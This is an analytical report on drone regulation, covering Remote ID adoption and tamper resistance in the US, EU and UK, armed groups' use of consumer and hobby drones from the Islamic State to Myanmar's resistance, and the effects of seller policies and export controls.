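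Not all of the other owners were breaking the rule. Some fly only at recognised sites, and others have stopped flying. Some probably own a drone that broadcasts but never added its serial number to their registration. The radio signal from these drones works, but an official who looks up the number won't find a name.

These figures leave out drones whose owners never registered them. If a quarter of all drones were unregistered, the traceable share would fall from 39.8 percent to about 30 percent. Nobody knows how many drones are unregistered. According to DroneXL, recreational registrations are "almost certainly understated" because many hobbyists don't know they have to register or don't bother. Remote ID sensors can't provide a full count because they miss every drone that doesn't broadcast, including many home-built and first-person-view aircraft.

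The FAA does not seem to have published a newer adoption rate. Unmanned Airspace quotes an FAA count of about 424,000 active commercial registrations at the end of 2025, but this doesn't show how many had Remote ID. The FAA reports that the average hobbyist owner had listed 1.26 aircraft in 2025, up from 0.97 in 2024. Hobbyists have to list a drone individually only if it has Remote ID, so adoption is probably rising. But the agency's survey suggests that these owners have three to five drones each, depending on which average one uses. Some of the unlisted drones may share a Remote ID module, which is legal.

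The recreational registry is also shrinking, with a net loss of about 2,900 owners a month in 2025. The FAA takes this as a sign that the hobby may be declining, but the registry would also shrink if people let their registrations lapse and kept flying.

Low adoption of remote identification makes it harder to pick out dangerous drones. Suppose 100 drones fly near a stadium in a year, and one of them is hostile and silent, meaning it doesn't broadcast its identity. If 40 percent of the harmless drones are silent too, the guards will have about 41 silent drones to check. If only 2 percent of the harmless ones are silent, they will have about three.

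### Receivers and police access

Remote ID uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth so that ordinary phones can pick it up. Pierce Aerospace, which supplied the receivers for A50, estimates a range of about 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) in towns and 7 nautical miles (13 kilometres) in the countryside. The United States has no national network of receivers, so a broadcast nobody picks up leaves no record.

The FAA originally proposed that drones also send their details over the internet to private companies. It dropped this requirement after public opposition and technical problems, arguing that broadcasting alone was cheaper and simpler, and would work without an internet connection. As a result, police can only pick up a drone's details if they have a receiver near it while it is flying.

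Many police forces did not know that they could use Remote ID. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Drones* (2024) that the state, local and tribal forces it contacted had little knowledge of the technology. The FAA was working on a way for police to look up drone owners, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was developing an app that would connect to it. Neither project had a timetable.

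By January 2026, the FAA had developed the lookup tool, the Drone Information Safety, Compliance, Verification, and Reporting interface (DiSCVR). Authorised users can check a drone's registration, compliance and flight permissions. At a conference that March, FAA officials showed police how to see registration data for drones flying nearby. DHS agencies can use the interface, but the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part and has no direct access. DHS had expected to finish its own app by August 2025. The GAO asked about it in January 2026 and still lists the matter as open.

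### Fines and arrests

The FAA has penalised few people. In February 2026, it announced fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 operations that broke the rules between 2023 and 2025. It also suspended or revoked the licences of eight pilots in 2025. It received more than 1,800 reports of drones near airports that year, though many were probably mistaken.

The agency gives no separate count of Remote ID violations, or of cases that Remote ID helped to solve. It described four of the fines in detail, and two were for flights in early 2023, before pilots had to comply with the rule. DroneXL (2026) reports that none of the people fined had a commercial pilot certificate or had registered their drone as required. If so, searching the registry for their serial numbers would have found nothing, and investigators must have identified them some other way.

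The FAA (2026) has since tried to speed up enforcement, which it said its usual legal process delayed. In April 2026, it set up a programme called DETER, which offers eligible pilots a much smaller fine or shorter suspension if they settle quickly. A new policy also requires legal action when a drone flight endangers the public, enters restricted airspace or helps someone commit another crime.

Police can act more easily at a large event, where they are already present. Skores (2026), in *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events*, describes a crackdown around the 2026 tournament. One person facing charges, a 26-year-old, had allegedly been trying to film a church in Houston. If that was all he wanted, his flight looks more like careless use than deliberate misuse.

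Remote ID does not yet seem to deter many pilots. Every drone in A50 was broadcasting its identity, yet more than a fifth of the flights went above 400 feet. Some of those pilots may not have known the limit or may have had permission, but others probably knew that nobody was likely to look for them.

### Tamper resistance in software that anyone can change

Remote ID is useful only while the owner leaves it switched on. Part 89 therefore requires manufacturers to design drones "in a way that reduces the ability of a person to tamper" with Remote ID. This requirement is awkward for open-source autopilots, which are meant to let owners change the software.

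Some hobbyists had heard that the FAA would reject any open-source system. In the forum thread *ArduPilot OpenDroneID Support*, Andrew Tridgell called this "complete nonsense". He said that ArduPilot's developers had asked the FAA directly and learned that nothing prevented an open-source solution. He also pointed to the word "reduces" in the rule, which requires manufacturers to make tampering harder but doesn't specify how much harder.

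ArduPilot added Remote ID in August 2022 using code from Open Drone ID, a project that publishes free software for creating and reading Remote ID messages. *ArduPilot RemoteID Support* (Tridgell, Henderson et al., 2022) explained to manufacturers that, besides this code, they would need a suitable transmitter, ground-control software to supply the pilot's position, and certification from the FAA and the radio regulator.

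The project's guides describe several kinds of protection, and each manufacturer decides how many to use:

- **A special board number.** ArduPilot's *Building Firmware for Production* explains how to give a flight controller its own type number. The usual tools then refuse to load standard firmware onto it. The bootloader, a small program that starts the firmware, also refuses any version made for a different number.
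- **Read-only settings.** The manufacturer fixes the Remote ID settings when it builds the firmware, so the owner can't turn them off from a laptop.
- **Signed firmware.** The manufacturer creates a pair of digital keys and uses the private one to sign its firmware. According to ArduPilot's *Creating Tamperproof Firmware*, the autopilot will then run only firmware signed with the manufacturer's keys.
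- **A locked transmitter.** ArduPilot's *Remote ID (aka Drone ID)* describes firmware for a separate Remote ID module. The manufacturer can lock the module's settings and USB port, after which anyone who wants to change them needs the key.

Signing gives whoever holds the private key control of the drone's software. The code is still public and anyone can edit it, but an edited copy won't run on that drone. An owner determined to fly without Remote ID can replace the flight controller with an ordinary one and install the standard firmware.

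Locking the firmware may also conflict with the clause in ArduPilot's licence that lets owners of consumer drones replace the software. Tridgell said that people who raised this objection had not read the clause. It exempts devices whose software not even the manufacturer can replace, and it probably doesn't cover survey drones made for businesses. But a company that locks a consumer drone and keeps updating it may still breach the clause.

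The FAA (2021) exempts home-built drones from the manufacturing rules unless the builder sets out to make a drone with built-in Remote ID. It defines a home-built drone as one that an individual built solely for education or recreation. Amateurs can take the easier option of attaching an approved Remote ID module without changing the autopilot.

Builders disagreed about whether this was good enough. In another ArduPilot thread, *Offical Copter Release with Remote ID Support*, a hobbyist who also did drone research had bought a Remote ID transmitter and found that the official firmware lacked the settings for it. The hobbyist compiled a special version but thought most users could not do the same. Tridgell left Remote ID out of the standard firmware because he thought people would assume they only had to turn it on to comply.

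Another member recommended a stand-alone module, which would let the hobbyist keep updating the autopilot as before. The hobbyist replied that modules add weight, become expensive for anyone with several aircraft, and can't stop a drone from taking off. Owners can also remove a module because it is a separate device, so it makes amateurs traceable if they are willing to use it but does nothing about smugglers.

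### Rules in the EU and the UK

Drones in the EU have had to broadcast a similar signal since January 2024. *A Software-Defined Direct Remote Identification Broadcaster for a Fixed-Wing Maritime Rescue UAS*, Li's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes the rule as covering every drone above 250 grams. Exceptions include some older and home-built drones flown well away from people. The European signal includes the operator's registration number, so it identifies the person or company responsible as well as the aircraft.

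Li wrote a program that broadcasts the signal from a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that the rescue aircraft already carried. The program reads the aircraft's position from ArduPilot and creates the messages with the Open Drone ID code. This avoids the cost of a separate transmitter, but anyone who controls the Raspberry Pi can stop the program.

The UK began later, requiring new drones in most of its product classes to broadcast remote identification from 1 January 2026. The Civil Aviation Authority plans to extend the requirement in 2028 to older and home-built drones that have a camera and weigh at least 100 grams.

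### Who can see the pilot

Before governments required Remote ID, DJI's drones already broadcast an identity signal called DroneID. *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* (Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues, 2023) showed that this signal was not encrypted. The researchers decoded it with cheap radio equipment and could see the positions of both the drone and its pilot. Many people had believed, with DJI's encouragement, that only the police and other authorised users could read it.

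The team also found a way to turn the signal off, and used an ordinary GPS-spoofing app to fake the pilot's position. They discovered 16 security flaws in DJI devices, which DJI later fixed. Some of these could let a person with physical access forge a drone's serial number. Keeping its software closed and encrypted had not made DJI's drones tamper-proof either.

The US Remote ID signal is public by design. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone, including a neighbour angry about the noise, can see where the pilot of a standard Remote ID drone is standing. Only officials can match the drone's serial number to a name.

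Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who owns the drone shop RaceDayQuads, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the whole rule. He accepted that Remote ID was appropriate for genuine safety and security purposes, but argued that it would let the government track every pilot without a warrant, violating the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. He also argued that the FAA had made procedural mistakes when it wrote the rule.

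He lost in July 2022. In the ruling, often called *RaceDayQuads v. FAA*, Pillard (2022), in *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson*, wrote that people who fly drones outdoors, in plain view, generally can't expect the aircraft's location to be private. Because Brennan wanted the court to throw out the entire rule, he had to show that it was unconstitutional in every situation, and a few troubling examples were not enough. Judge Pillard gave three reasons why the rule did not authorise the surveillance he feared:

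- It required drones to have transmitters, but did not tell the police to monitor them.
- Flights were short and the signal was local. Recreational pilots flew for an average of only 94 minutes a month. In earlier Supreme Court cases, the police had collected days of a suspect's phone locations or tracked a car for 28 days. The FAA had no plans to store Remote ID data.
- The signal did not contain the owner's name, and the rule let only the FAA match a serial number to its registration records.

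The court also rejected Brennan's procedural arguments, but it left pilots free to sue over particular uses of Remote ID, such as following someone continuously or revealing what happens at a private home.

The gaps that make Remote ID weak for enforcement therefore also helped it survive in court. A national network of receivers would help police trace more pilots, but it could also create the kind of long-term record that the judges thought was missing. Private companies can already create smaller records. For example, during A50, Pierce Aerospace's receivers sent every broadcast they picked up to the company's server. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so it would mainly matter if officials obtained such data.

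DiSCVR has already given more officials access to owners' details, and networked tracking may follow. The FAA told the GAO in May 2026 that Part 108, its rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight, would set out how to provide drones' positions over a network in real time. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version was still under federal review on December 3.

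## How armed groups adopted hobby drones

Rules, warnings and Remote ID work best on pilots who want to stay out of trouble. Armed groups, meaning organised fighting forces outside any state's military, have already decided to do harm and usually fly where regulators cannot enforce the rules. The best-documented example is the Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014. By the spring of 2017, it was using modified consumer drones to bomb its enemies two or three times a day.

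### The Islamic State's drones

In August 2014, the Islamic State released a video showing that it was flying the DJI Phantom, a ready-to-fly quadcopter that had come out the year before. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Drones in Iraq and Syria* (2016) notes that several sides in the war flew Phantoms, and that DJI held 70 percent of the consumer market in 2015. The Islamic State first used its drones as flying cameras to scout targets, film attacks for propaganda, guide suicide car bombers through the streets and correct mortar fire.

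In October 2016, two Kurdish soldiers took a downed Islamic State drone back to their base to inspect it, and a bomb hidden inside killed them. Three months later, the group released a video of quadcopters dropping small explosives on vehicles and people. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), a report for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, is the main account of what followed. It puts the peak in spring 2017, at between 60 and more than 100 bombing attacks a month. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded US special operations forces, recalled a day when about 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi campaign against the group almost stopped.

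In 2024, the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) and Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons, published the *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. It cites 338 reports of drone use by the group over a longer period, from September 2016 to February 2018, of which 262 involved attacks. Three months at the peak rate would produce 180 to 300 attacks, so the two figures are compatible if most of the bombing happened in one spring.

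Military officials believed that the bombs killed more than a dozen people in total, a small number for such a bloody war. They injured many more. Rassler quotes a Mosul surgeon who said in February 2017 that drone attacks were sending ten or more patients to his hospital every day. The bombing also frightened people and made good footage. Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage argue in *The Islamic State Drone Program* that the group's main innovation was in propaganda.

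### What turned a product into a programme

Many armed groups could have bought a Phantom drone in 2014, so the aircraft alone doesn't explain the Islamic State's drone campaign. The group also had money, a steady supply of replacements, an organisation that standardised the work, and time to practise.

The Islamic State didn't need much money to adopt hobby drones. Papers that its fighters left behind in Mosul recorded spending of thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment, which a group that governed cities could easily afford.

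Replacements were harder to get. Rassler found that the group bought from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Nine of the companies were in the United States and Canada, and their sales appear in evidence from an American terrorism case. Conflict Armament Research identified the other seven, in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait, by tracing nine drones found on the battlefield. No company appears in both sources, which suggests that the group had more than one supply network.

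Two Bangladeshi brothers, Siful Haque Sujan and Ataul Haque Sobuj, ran the best-known network. They used their technology businesses in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain as fronts to send money and equipment to the Islamic State. From October 2014 to August 2015, Sujan ordered drone parts, rocket parts and anti-surveillance equipment, often under false names. Much of it went to Sanliurfa, a Turkish city about an hour's drive from a border town that the Islamic State held. On one day in March 2015, he placed 12 orders with one company for the same $1,376 batch of drone parts, spending more than $16,000.

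These purchases appear to have been legal. Routine checks stopped a few of them. One company cancelled an order for ten devices that detect hidden trackers because it would deliver only to the address on the payment account. Turkish authorities held a shipment of rocket test equipment and returned it to the seller. Investigators believe the group wanted this first set of parts for a project to counter American drones, so the orders may have contributed little to the bombing. Rassler thinks the network turned to buying complete drones and parts for arming them after an air strike killed Sujan in December 2015.

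Several of the nine traced drones were bought in one country and activated in another before fighters used them in Iraq or Syria. One came from an Indian website in August 2016. Its activation record pointed to the United Kingdom that November, and it turned up in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar soon afterwards. Activation records can help investigators, but they can also give a false location.

The group's own documents show how it organised its drone unit. The Combating Terrorism Center (2017) analysed 21 of them from a building in Mosul, apparently all from 2015. The unit belonged to a committee for military manufacturing, and its pilots reported each mission on a standard four-page form. They recorded the crew, the route, the condition of the equipment, and whether the mission had succeeded and why. Completed forms came from two Iraqi provinces, so someone was collecting results centrally.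 The form already listed bombing as a type of mission, about a year before the first deaths.

An industry expert told the centre that a "sophisticated high schooler" could have put the equipment together. The Islamic State's advantage was that it could do the same work repeatedly. It controlled factories, and its rocket and mortar workshops already followed shared specifications and had inspectors to check the results. Rassler concludes that the group managed its drones in a similar way.

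The Islamic State also had places to train drone pilots. It ran schools for them, and both completed forms in the Mosul collection describe practice flights. It recruited drone developers from abroad and asked engineers and scientists for advice through channels on the messaging app Telegram. Hobbyists on DIY Drones learned in much the same way, by flying, crashing and asking strangers for help, but the Islamic State could pay people to do it full time.

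### No-fly zones over Iraq and Syria

In late February 2017, DJI quietly added no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria. Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017) reported that Kevin Finisterre, the security consultant who had criticised DJI's geofencing, noticed them in the company's flight app. US-backed Iraqi troops were attacking Mosul at the time. Rassler cites a news report that attributed the zone over Mosul to the US-led coalition, so DJI may have been acting at a government's request.

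The Islamic State reportedly got round the restrictions, though Rassler was unsure how well its methods worked.

The zones didn't obviously reduce attacks, which peaked in the months after the zones were introduced. The National's *Drone manufacturer updates software to prevent devices being flown in ISIL territory* said in April that the group was still using armed commercial drones to defend the Syrian town of Tabqa. There might have been more attacks without the zones. But the zones came in a software update, which would have missed any drone that stayed offline, and they couldn't affect other brands or aircraft the group built itself.

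DJI didn't claim to have a solution. It had designed its geofences for law-abiding pilots, and its spokesman Adam Lisberg told Vice that it had not wanted to get into an arms race. Pilots with a good reason to fly in Iraq or Syria, such as journalists, could apply for an exception, but a reply might take several days. Geofences would also block Iraqi forces, who by April 2017 had copied the Islamic State and were dropping explosives from commercial drones.

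### Why the attacks fell

In September 2017, there were only seven reported sightings of Islamic State drones. Sightings should normally outnumber attacks, so the bombing had almost ended.

That summer, American aircraft destroyed several drone depots, workshops and pilot schools. They also killed eight commanders whom the US military held responsible for obtaining, arming and distributing drones. The group lost Mosul in July. Soldiers had also learned to watch the sky, and more of them had equipment for stopping drones. This all happened within a few months, so it's impossible to say how much each change contributed.

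Arrests of suppliers probably explain less of the fall. Sujan's death and the first police raids on the brothers' companies came more than a year before the peak, so other suppliers, or Sobuj himself, must have kept the supplies coming. Spanish police arrested Sobuj on 22 September 2017, after the attacks had already collapsed. Breaking up the network didn't prevent the campaign, though it may have delayed it or kept it smaller.

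Loss of territory is a better explanation because it damaged every part of the programme. A group in retreat has less money and fewer safe places to receive parcels, run workshops and train pilots. It can still buy a quadcopter but will struggle to replace dozens every month.

### The Houthis and Iranian support

Many other groups have since taken up drones. The UN report cites an estimate of 65 criminal, insurgent or terrorist organisations that can obtain them, while Daily Maverick (2025) reports that Kerry Chávez and other researchers counted 57 armed groups. These totals include groups that use drones only to film or scout.

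Yemen's Houthi movement has gone furthest, largely with Iranian help. In 2018, it claimed to have attacked Dubai's airport, about 1,200 kilometres away, and in 2022 a Houthi attack on the United Arab Emirates hit three oil tankers and killed several workers. *On the Horizon*, an article in the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, cites American intelligence estimates from February 2024 that put the ranges of three Houthi drones at 900, 1,800 and 2,500 kilometres. A consumer quadcopter has a range of only a few kilometres. Iran's Revolutionary Guards supplied designs, technology and training. The Houthis also buy commercial components, including cheap electronics, on the world market, but hobby products alone would not have given them such long-range weapons.

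Hezbollah in Lebanon, which also had an Iranian sponsor, flew a drone over northern Israel in 2004, three years before Chris Anderson opened DIY Drones. A state sponsor could therefore give an armed group drones before hobbyists had written an autopilot.

### Colombia and Mexico

In 2002, Colombia's army recovered nine model aeroplanes from the FARC, a Marxist guerrilla movement, which had apparently used them to smuggle drugs. This was an early case of an armed group acquiring unmanned aircraft without a state sponsor. Shops already sold model aircraft, and a smuggler who only needed to carry a small load could manage without an autopilot.

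In October 2017, Mexican police arrested four men in Guanajuato with a rifle and a ready-made commercial drone carrying an explosive. The men had no known state sponsor. The authorities didn't say which organisation they belonged to, but several drug gangs were fighting over the area, including the Sinaloa and Jalisco New Generation cartels. Rassler treats this as a possible imitation of the Islamic State, whose videos had been online for nine months. The timing fits, but the men could have had the idea themselves.

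A year later, Venezuelan military defectors used commercial drones carrying explosives to try to assassinate President Nicolás Maduro. Attackers who want to use only one or two drones don't need the Islamic State's supply network or forms.

### The Sahel in 2025 and 2026

Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), an al-Qaeda affiliate, is the most active drone user in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) reports that JNIM carried out the region's first documented drone strike by an armed group in September 2023, on a militia camp in central Mali. By early July 2026, Lyammouri and Milnes had recorded 245 drone incidents involving four groups in the Sahel and the neighbouring Lake Chad area.

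Other counts are lower because they cover less:

| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lyammouri and Milnes | Incidents involving four groups in seven countries, September 2023 to July 2026 | 245 |
| The Guardian | Cases of drone violence involving JNIM in the Sahel, over three years | More than 100 |
| Channel Africa | JNIM drone strikes in Burkina Faso and Mali since 2023 | At least 69 |

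The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) and Channel Africa's *Jihadist groups expand drone warfare across West Africa* both draw on ACLED, a research organisation that records political violence. Even the basic facts of an attack can be uncertain. Serwat (2026), in *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack*, pointed out that when an Islamic State affiliate attacked the airport in Niger's capital in January 2026, some reports described drones carrying explosives and others only mortars and rocket-propelled grenades.

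JNIM began with commercial quadcopters. By February 2025 it was also flying first-person-view drones, the type that hobbyists race, and that April it attacked an army post in Togo by crashing a drone into it. Since then, it has kept up frequent but simpler attacks. Lyammouri and Milnes think JNIM prefers to drop explosives because it can then reuse the drone.

The most capable of the four groups is the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a non-jihadist Tuareg separatist movement in northern Mali. In March 2026, it sent about 25 drones against a military camp at Gao airport. Satellite images from the next day showed no major damage, but the attack must have taken a lot of preparation. Lyammouri and Milnes used Ukrainian training data to estimate that the FLA's 18 pilots needed about 8,600 hours of training and 180 practice drones, or roughly 480 hours and ten drones each. Nobody observed this training,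 and the researchers had to adjust the Ukrainian figures for heat, dust and recruits with less gaming experience, so the true numbers could be quite different.

Lyammouri and Milnes conclude that a shortage of drones now limits these four groups more than a shortage of skill. When the FLA and JNIM attacked the town of Kidal together in April 2026, the FLA's footage showed only four drone strikes. Ukraine, by comparison, produced an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024. To get near that scale, a group would need factories or a state sponsor, and Lyammouri and Milnes say none of the four has either.

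Knowledge seems to spread more easily than drones do. The time it takes one group in the region to adopt another's new method has fallen to as little as two months. Goxho (2026) argues that lessons from Ukraine reach the Sahel faster and travel further than lessons from the Islamic State did. Armed groups can learn a good deal from videos of other people's attacks, without published code or a foreign trainer.

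### Myanmar's resistance

It is harder to judge whether controls on armed groups are good in Myanmar than in the case of the Islamic State, because many people regard Myanmar's resistance as legitimate. The country's army overthrew an elected government in February 2021, and hundreds of groups have fought it since. Some are long-established ethnic armies, and others formed in response to the coup.

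ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) dates the first reported resistance drone attack to December 2021. By mid-2025, ACLED had counted more than 2,100 resistance drone strike events in over 600 places. It counts all strikes on one place in one day as a single event and excludes strikes during battles, so the number of individual strikes must be higher.

*How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) claims that more than 90 percent of drone attacks by such groups occur in the Middle East and North Africa, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. If Myanmar's 2,100 events made up all of the remaining 10 percent, the Middle East and North Africa would need about 19,000. Yet ACLED ranks Myanmar third in the world for drone events, behind Ukraine and Russia. The 90 percent figure probably comes from a different period or a narrower definition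 of an attack.

Myanmar's resistance started with shop-bought drones made for photography and farming, then learned to assemble its own from commercial parts, which could fly farther and carry heavier loads. A group called Shar Htoo Waw provides training and materials to other units. Geopolitical Monitor's *An Inside View into Drone Warfare in Myanmar* describes the jungle compound of one unit, led by a 27-year-old, which has workstations for building, repairing and programming drones and a bomb shelter under each.

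Kadidal reports in *UAV attack on Myanmar capital part of co-ordinated effort, says official* that drones made in Myanmar struck the capital, Naypyidaw, in April 2024. That November, the resistance sent 24 drones against an air base and a nearby army base. The operation took almost a year to plan, and the resistance lost a dozen drones in the trials and the attack.

In 2022, a man quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Drones level playing field for Myanmar's armed opposition against powerful military* said the work was so difficult that someone else was obviously providing the fighters with technical knowledge. The later workshops suggest that young people with technical skills could do much of the work themselves, though they may well have learned from foreigners online.

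Drones are the resistance's only aircraft. The military has jets and helicopters and carried out 1,134 airstrikes in the first five months of 2025. Its own drones had killed at least 191 people by then, including at least 158 civilians. Someone who thinks these villages have a right to defend themselves may be glad that nobody could stop the resistance from buying quadcopters.

Most controls on the technology itself would have affected the resistance and the Islamic State alike. If DJI had drawn a no-fly zone over Myanmar in 2022, it would have hindered the resistance but not the military's jets. ArduPilot's code of conduct also rules out helping either side with weapons. A company could make an exception for the resistance, but it would then have to decide which of several hundred groups deserved one and whether a customer really belonged to one of them. *Myanmar's Drone Wars* (The Diplomat,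 2022) reports that even the shadow government opposing the military, which encourages resistance groups to follow its code of conduct, said there were too many to communicate with them all.

Armed drones can harm bystanders even when the group flying them has a legitimate cause. In November 2023, a military jammer cut the link to a resistance drone that was carrying a bomb. The drone crashed into a monastery, destroying the building and injuring a novice monk.

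The resistance also lost its lead. The military formed its own drone unit in 2024 and has since used home-made aircraft that closely resemble the resistance's. Resistance fighters believe the military copied their designs, though ACLED says both sides may have taken plans from the same outside source. Jamming and Chinese export limits have also reduced the number of resistance attacks since late 2024. Even someone who supports the resistance can therefore doubt that open access to drones favours the weaker side for long.

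### Did open designs or cheap products matter more?

People who blame hobbyists for these attacks may mean that open designs enabled armed groups to carry them out, or that cheap consumer products did. Reports of attacks rarely identify the drone's firmware, so the open-source code column below relies partly on inference.

| Group | Aircraft | Role of open-source code | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
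| Islamic State | Bought quadcopters; fixed-wing aircraft it built or adapted | None needed for DJI quadcopters; possible in fixed-wing aircraft | Foreign recruits and online advice |
| Houthis | Mostly Iranian designs, with some commercial parts | No sign that it mattered | Iran |
| FARC, 2002 | Model aeroplanes | None from ArduPilot, which didn't exist yet | None known |
| Guanajuato suspects, 2017 | Bought drone | No sign that it mattered | Perhaps the Islamic State's videos |
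| JNIM and the FLA | Bought quadcopters and first-person-view drones; the FLA also adapted a larger surveillance drone | Likely in first-person-view drones | Lessons from other groups and from Ukraine |
| Myanmar's resistance | Bought drones, then its own builds | Likely in its own builds | Local training groups; perhaps foreigners online |

The evidence that open designs enabled the Islamic State's main bombing campaign is weak. The group's DJI quadcopters came with closed firmware that kept them stable and held their position, so fighters did not need an open-source autopilot such as ArduPilot.

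The group may have used open-source code in its fixed-wing aircraft. Its shopping lists included popular hobby airframes, and its mission form had a space for waypoints, the stored positions that an autopilot follows. One form recorded a flight about eight kilometres from the launch site. An open-source autopilot would have been a cheap way to fly such a mission, but a commercial one could also have done it.

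Recent armed groups are more likely to have used open code. Many hobbyists fly first-person-view drones with Betaflight or similar open firmware, so groups that adopted these drones probably use it too, even if they bought them ready-made and never looked at the code. Direct evidence is scarce. In the ArduPilot forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, the user who complained about military drones said that many of the pictures came from the Middle East and showed products such as Pixhawk. It's unclear from the post who flew the drones, and some may have belonged to states. Operation Spider's Web used ArduPilot, but a state security service carried it out.

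Much more evidence supports the role of cheap consumer products. All nine Islamic State drones that Conflict Armament Research traced were commercial models, and the UN report finds that armed groups get drones mainly from commercial sources. Myanmar's resistance and JNIM both started with commercial drones.

Armed groups could have drones for years before attacking with them. The Islamic State had a Phantom by August 2014 and first killed someone with a drone 26 months later. JNIM was filming propaganda from commercial drones in 2018, five years before its first documented drone strike. Myanmar's resistance made its first reported drone attack only ten months after the coup. By then it could copy other groups, and it urgently needed a way to fight an army that had aircraft.

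The Islamic State could have run much the same quadcopter campaign without open-source code. If it hadn't had cheap consumer drones, it would have had to rely on fixed-wing aircraft, which can't hover over a target, and would probably have carried out far fewer attacks. Even without either, the Houthis could have got most of what they needed from Iran. For Myanmar's resistance, cheap consumer drones mattered most at the start, when few of its members knew how to build a drone. Open code probably matters more now that finished drones are harder to get and its workshops can build their own.

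## Controls on sales and parts, and defences against drones

Armed groups ignored the rules that regulators and manufacturers set for pilots. Companies and governments can still restrict the supply of drones and parts, or protect the places a drone might attack, without the pilot's cooperation.

### What a seller can refuse

Holybro sells flight controllers and other parts that run open-source autopilots. It refuses to sell to buyers who intend to build its products into weapons, targeting systems or military drones. It also refuses customers linked to Iran, North Korea, Russia, Belarus, Sudan, Cuba, Syria or the parts of Ukraine that Russia occupies. Customers must acknowledge these limits before they buy.

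A seller can check a delivery address much more easily than a buyer's purpose. The acknowledgement may stop a company that worries about legal consequences, but a buyer for an armed group can lie, as the Islamic State's suppliers did, or try another shop.

DJI went further in 2022, after reports that both sides in Ukraine were using its drones. Ukraine had asked the company to ground the ones that Russian forces were flying. Instead, on 26 April, DJI suspended all business in Russia and Ukraine. DJI (2022) said it did so because it was reviewing its legal obligations. These included China's Export Control Law, according to a spokesperson quoted in Caixin's *Drone-Maker DJI Temporarily Stops Doing Business in Russia and Ukraine* (2022). Another spokesman, Adam Lisberg, told Gordon (2022) that DJI wanted to help ensure that nobody used its drones in combat. ZDNet's *DJI temporarily suspends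 operations in Russia and Ukraine* reports that the company had already refused some requests for customised drones.

The halt had no effect on drones that people already owned, and soldiers on both sides kept flying DJI models that volunteers and dealers bought in other countries. In March 2023, the New York Times reported that Russian customs records showed more than $12 million of drones and parts arriving from China since the invasion, often through small traders. That is enough to buy about 6,000 quadcopters at $2,000 each. Customs records miss drones that people carry in their luggage. Nobody has published an estimate of how many more would have reached the front if DJI had kept selling.

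### China's export controls

The Chinese government has more power over supply than any company, because Chinese factories make most of the world's small drones and many of the motors, batteries and circuit boards in the rest. From September 2023, China's Ministry of Commerce required exporters to get licences for some high-performance drones and for equipment such as certain engines, radios and thermal cameras. It also placed temporary controls on some consumer drones and banned exports of any other civilian drone that the exporter knew was for military use. A year later it lifted the temporary controls but kept a ban on exports for military or terrorist purposes.

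China's stated aim for the controls was to protect national security and keep civilian drones out of wars. The controls also give China influence over countries that depend on its parts, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive matters.

A ban on knowingly exporting drones for war has the same gap as ArduPilot's promise not to knowingly help with weapons, because people can avoid finding out how their drones or code will be used. For example, a trader can sell 500 quadcopters to a dealer in a third country without asking where they will go. Investigators saw this kind of diversion in Iraq and Syria, where several of the Islamic State's drones had been bought in one country and activated in another.

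Even so, export limits can hurt a group that needs a steady supply, as they have hurt Myanmar's resistance.

### The US restriction on foreign drones

Drones use radio, so a new model normally needs an equipment authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can sell it in the United States. On 22 December 2025, the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical parts to its Covered List, which makes them ineligible for new authorisations. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that this includes drones American companies make abroad. Models the FCC had already approved can be exempt, and owners can keep flying the drones they already own.

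The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) explains the decision and includes a security assessment by several agencies. The agencies were mainly worried about foreign governments. A manufacturer could pass on images and locations from flights over American territory, or use a software update to disable drones that police depend on. They also wanted American factories to be able to meet demand in a war.

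Misuse by individuals was part of the case too. The assessment mentions drug smuggling by cartels and possible attacks on crowds at the World Cup and the Olympics. But a drone's country of manufacture makes little difference to whether a smuggler can use it. An American drone can carry the same parcel into a prison, and a higher price is unlikely to put off a gang that earns far more than the drone costs from the delivery.

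The list of critical parts includes flight controllers, motors, batteries, cameras and ground stations, along with their software. Hobbyists use many of these to build their own aircraft. The government has since made some exceptions. *Latest FCC, DOJ, DHS Actions on Drones Indicate an Increased Focus* (Inman, Goel and colleagues, 2026) lists temporary ones for certain Chinese toy drones, products that meet a "Buy American" standard and drones on a government list of cleared models.

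Sellers can also get round a rule about a particular manufacturer simply by selling its products under another name. Moon (2026), in *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands*, reports that the FCC suspected several companies of doing this with DJI products. In July 2026 the FCC proposed fining eight companies, some of which sold alleged rebrands, a total of about $200,000. As Inman and colleagues explain, the proposed fines were for failing to answer the FCC's questions, so they don't prove that the products were DJI's.

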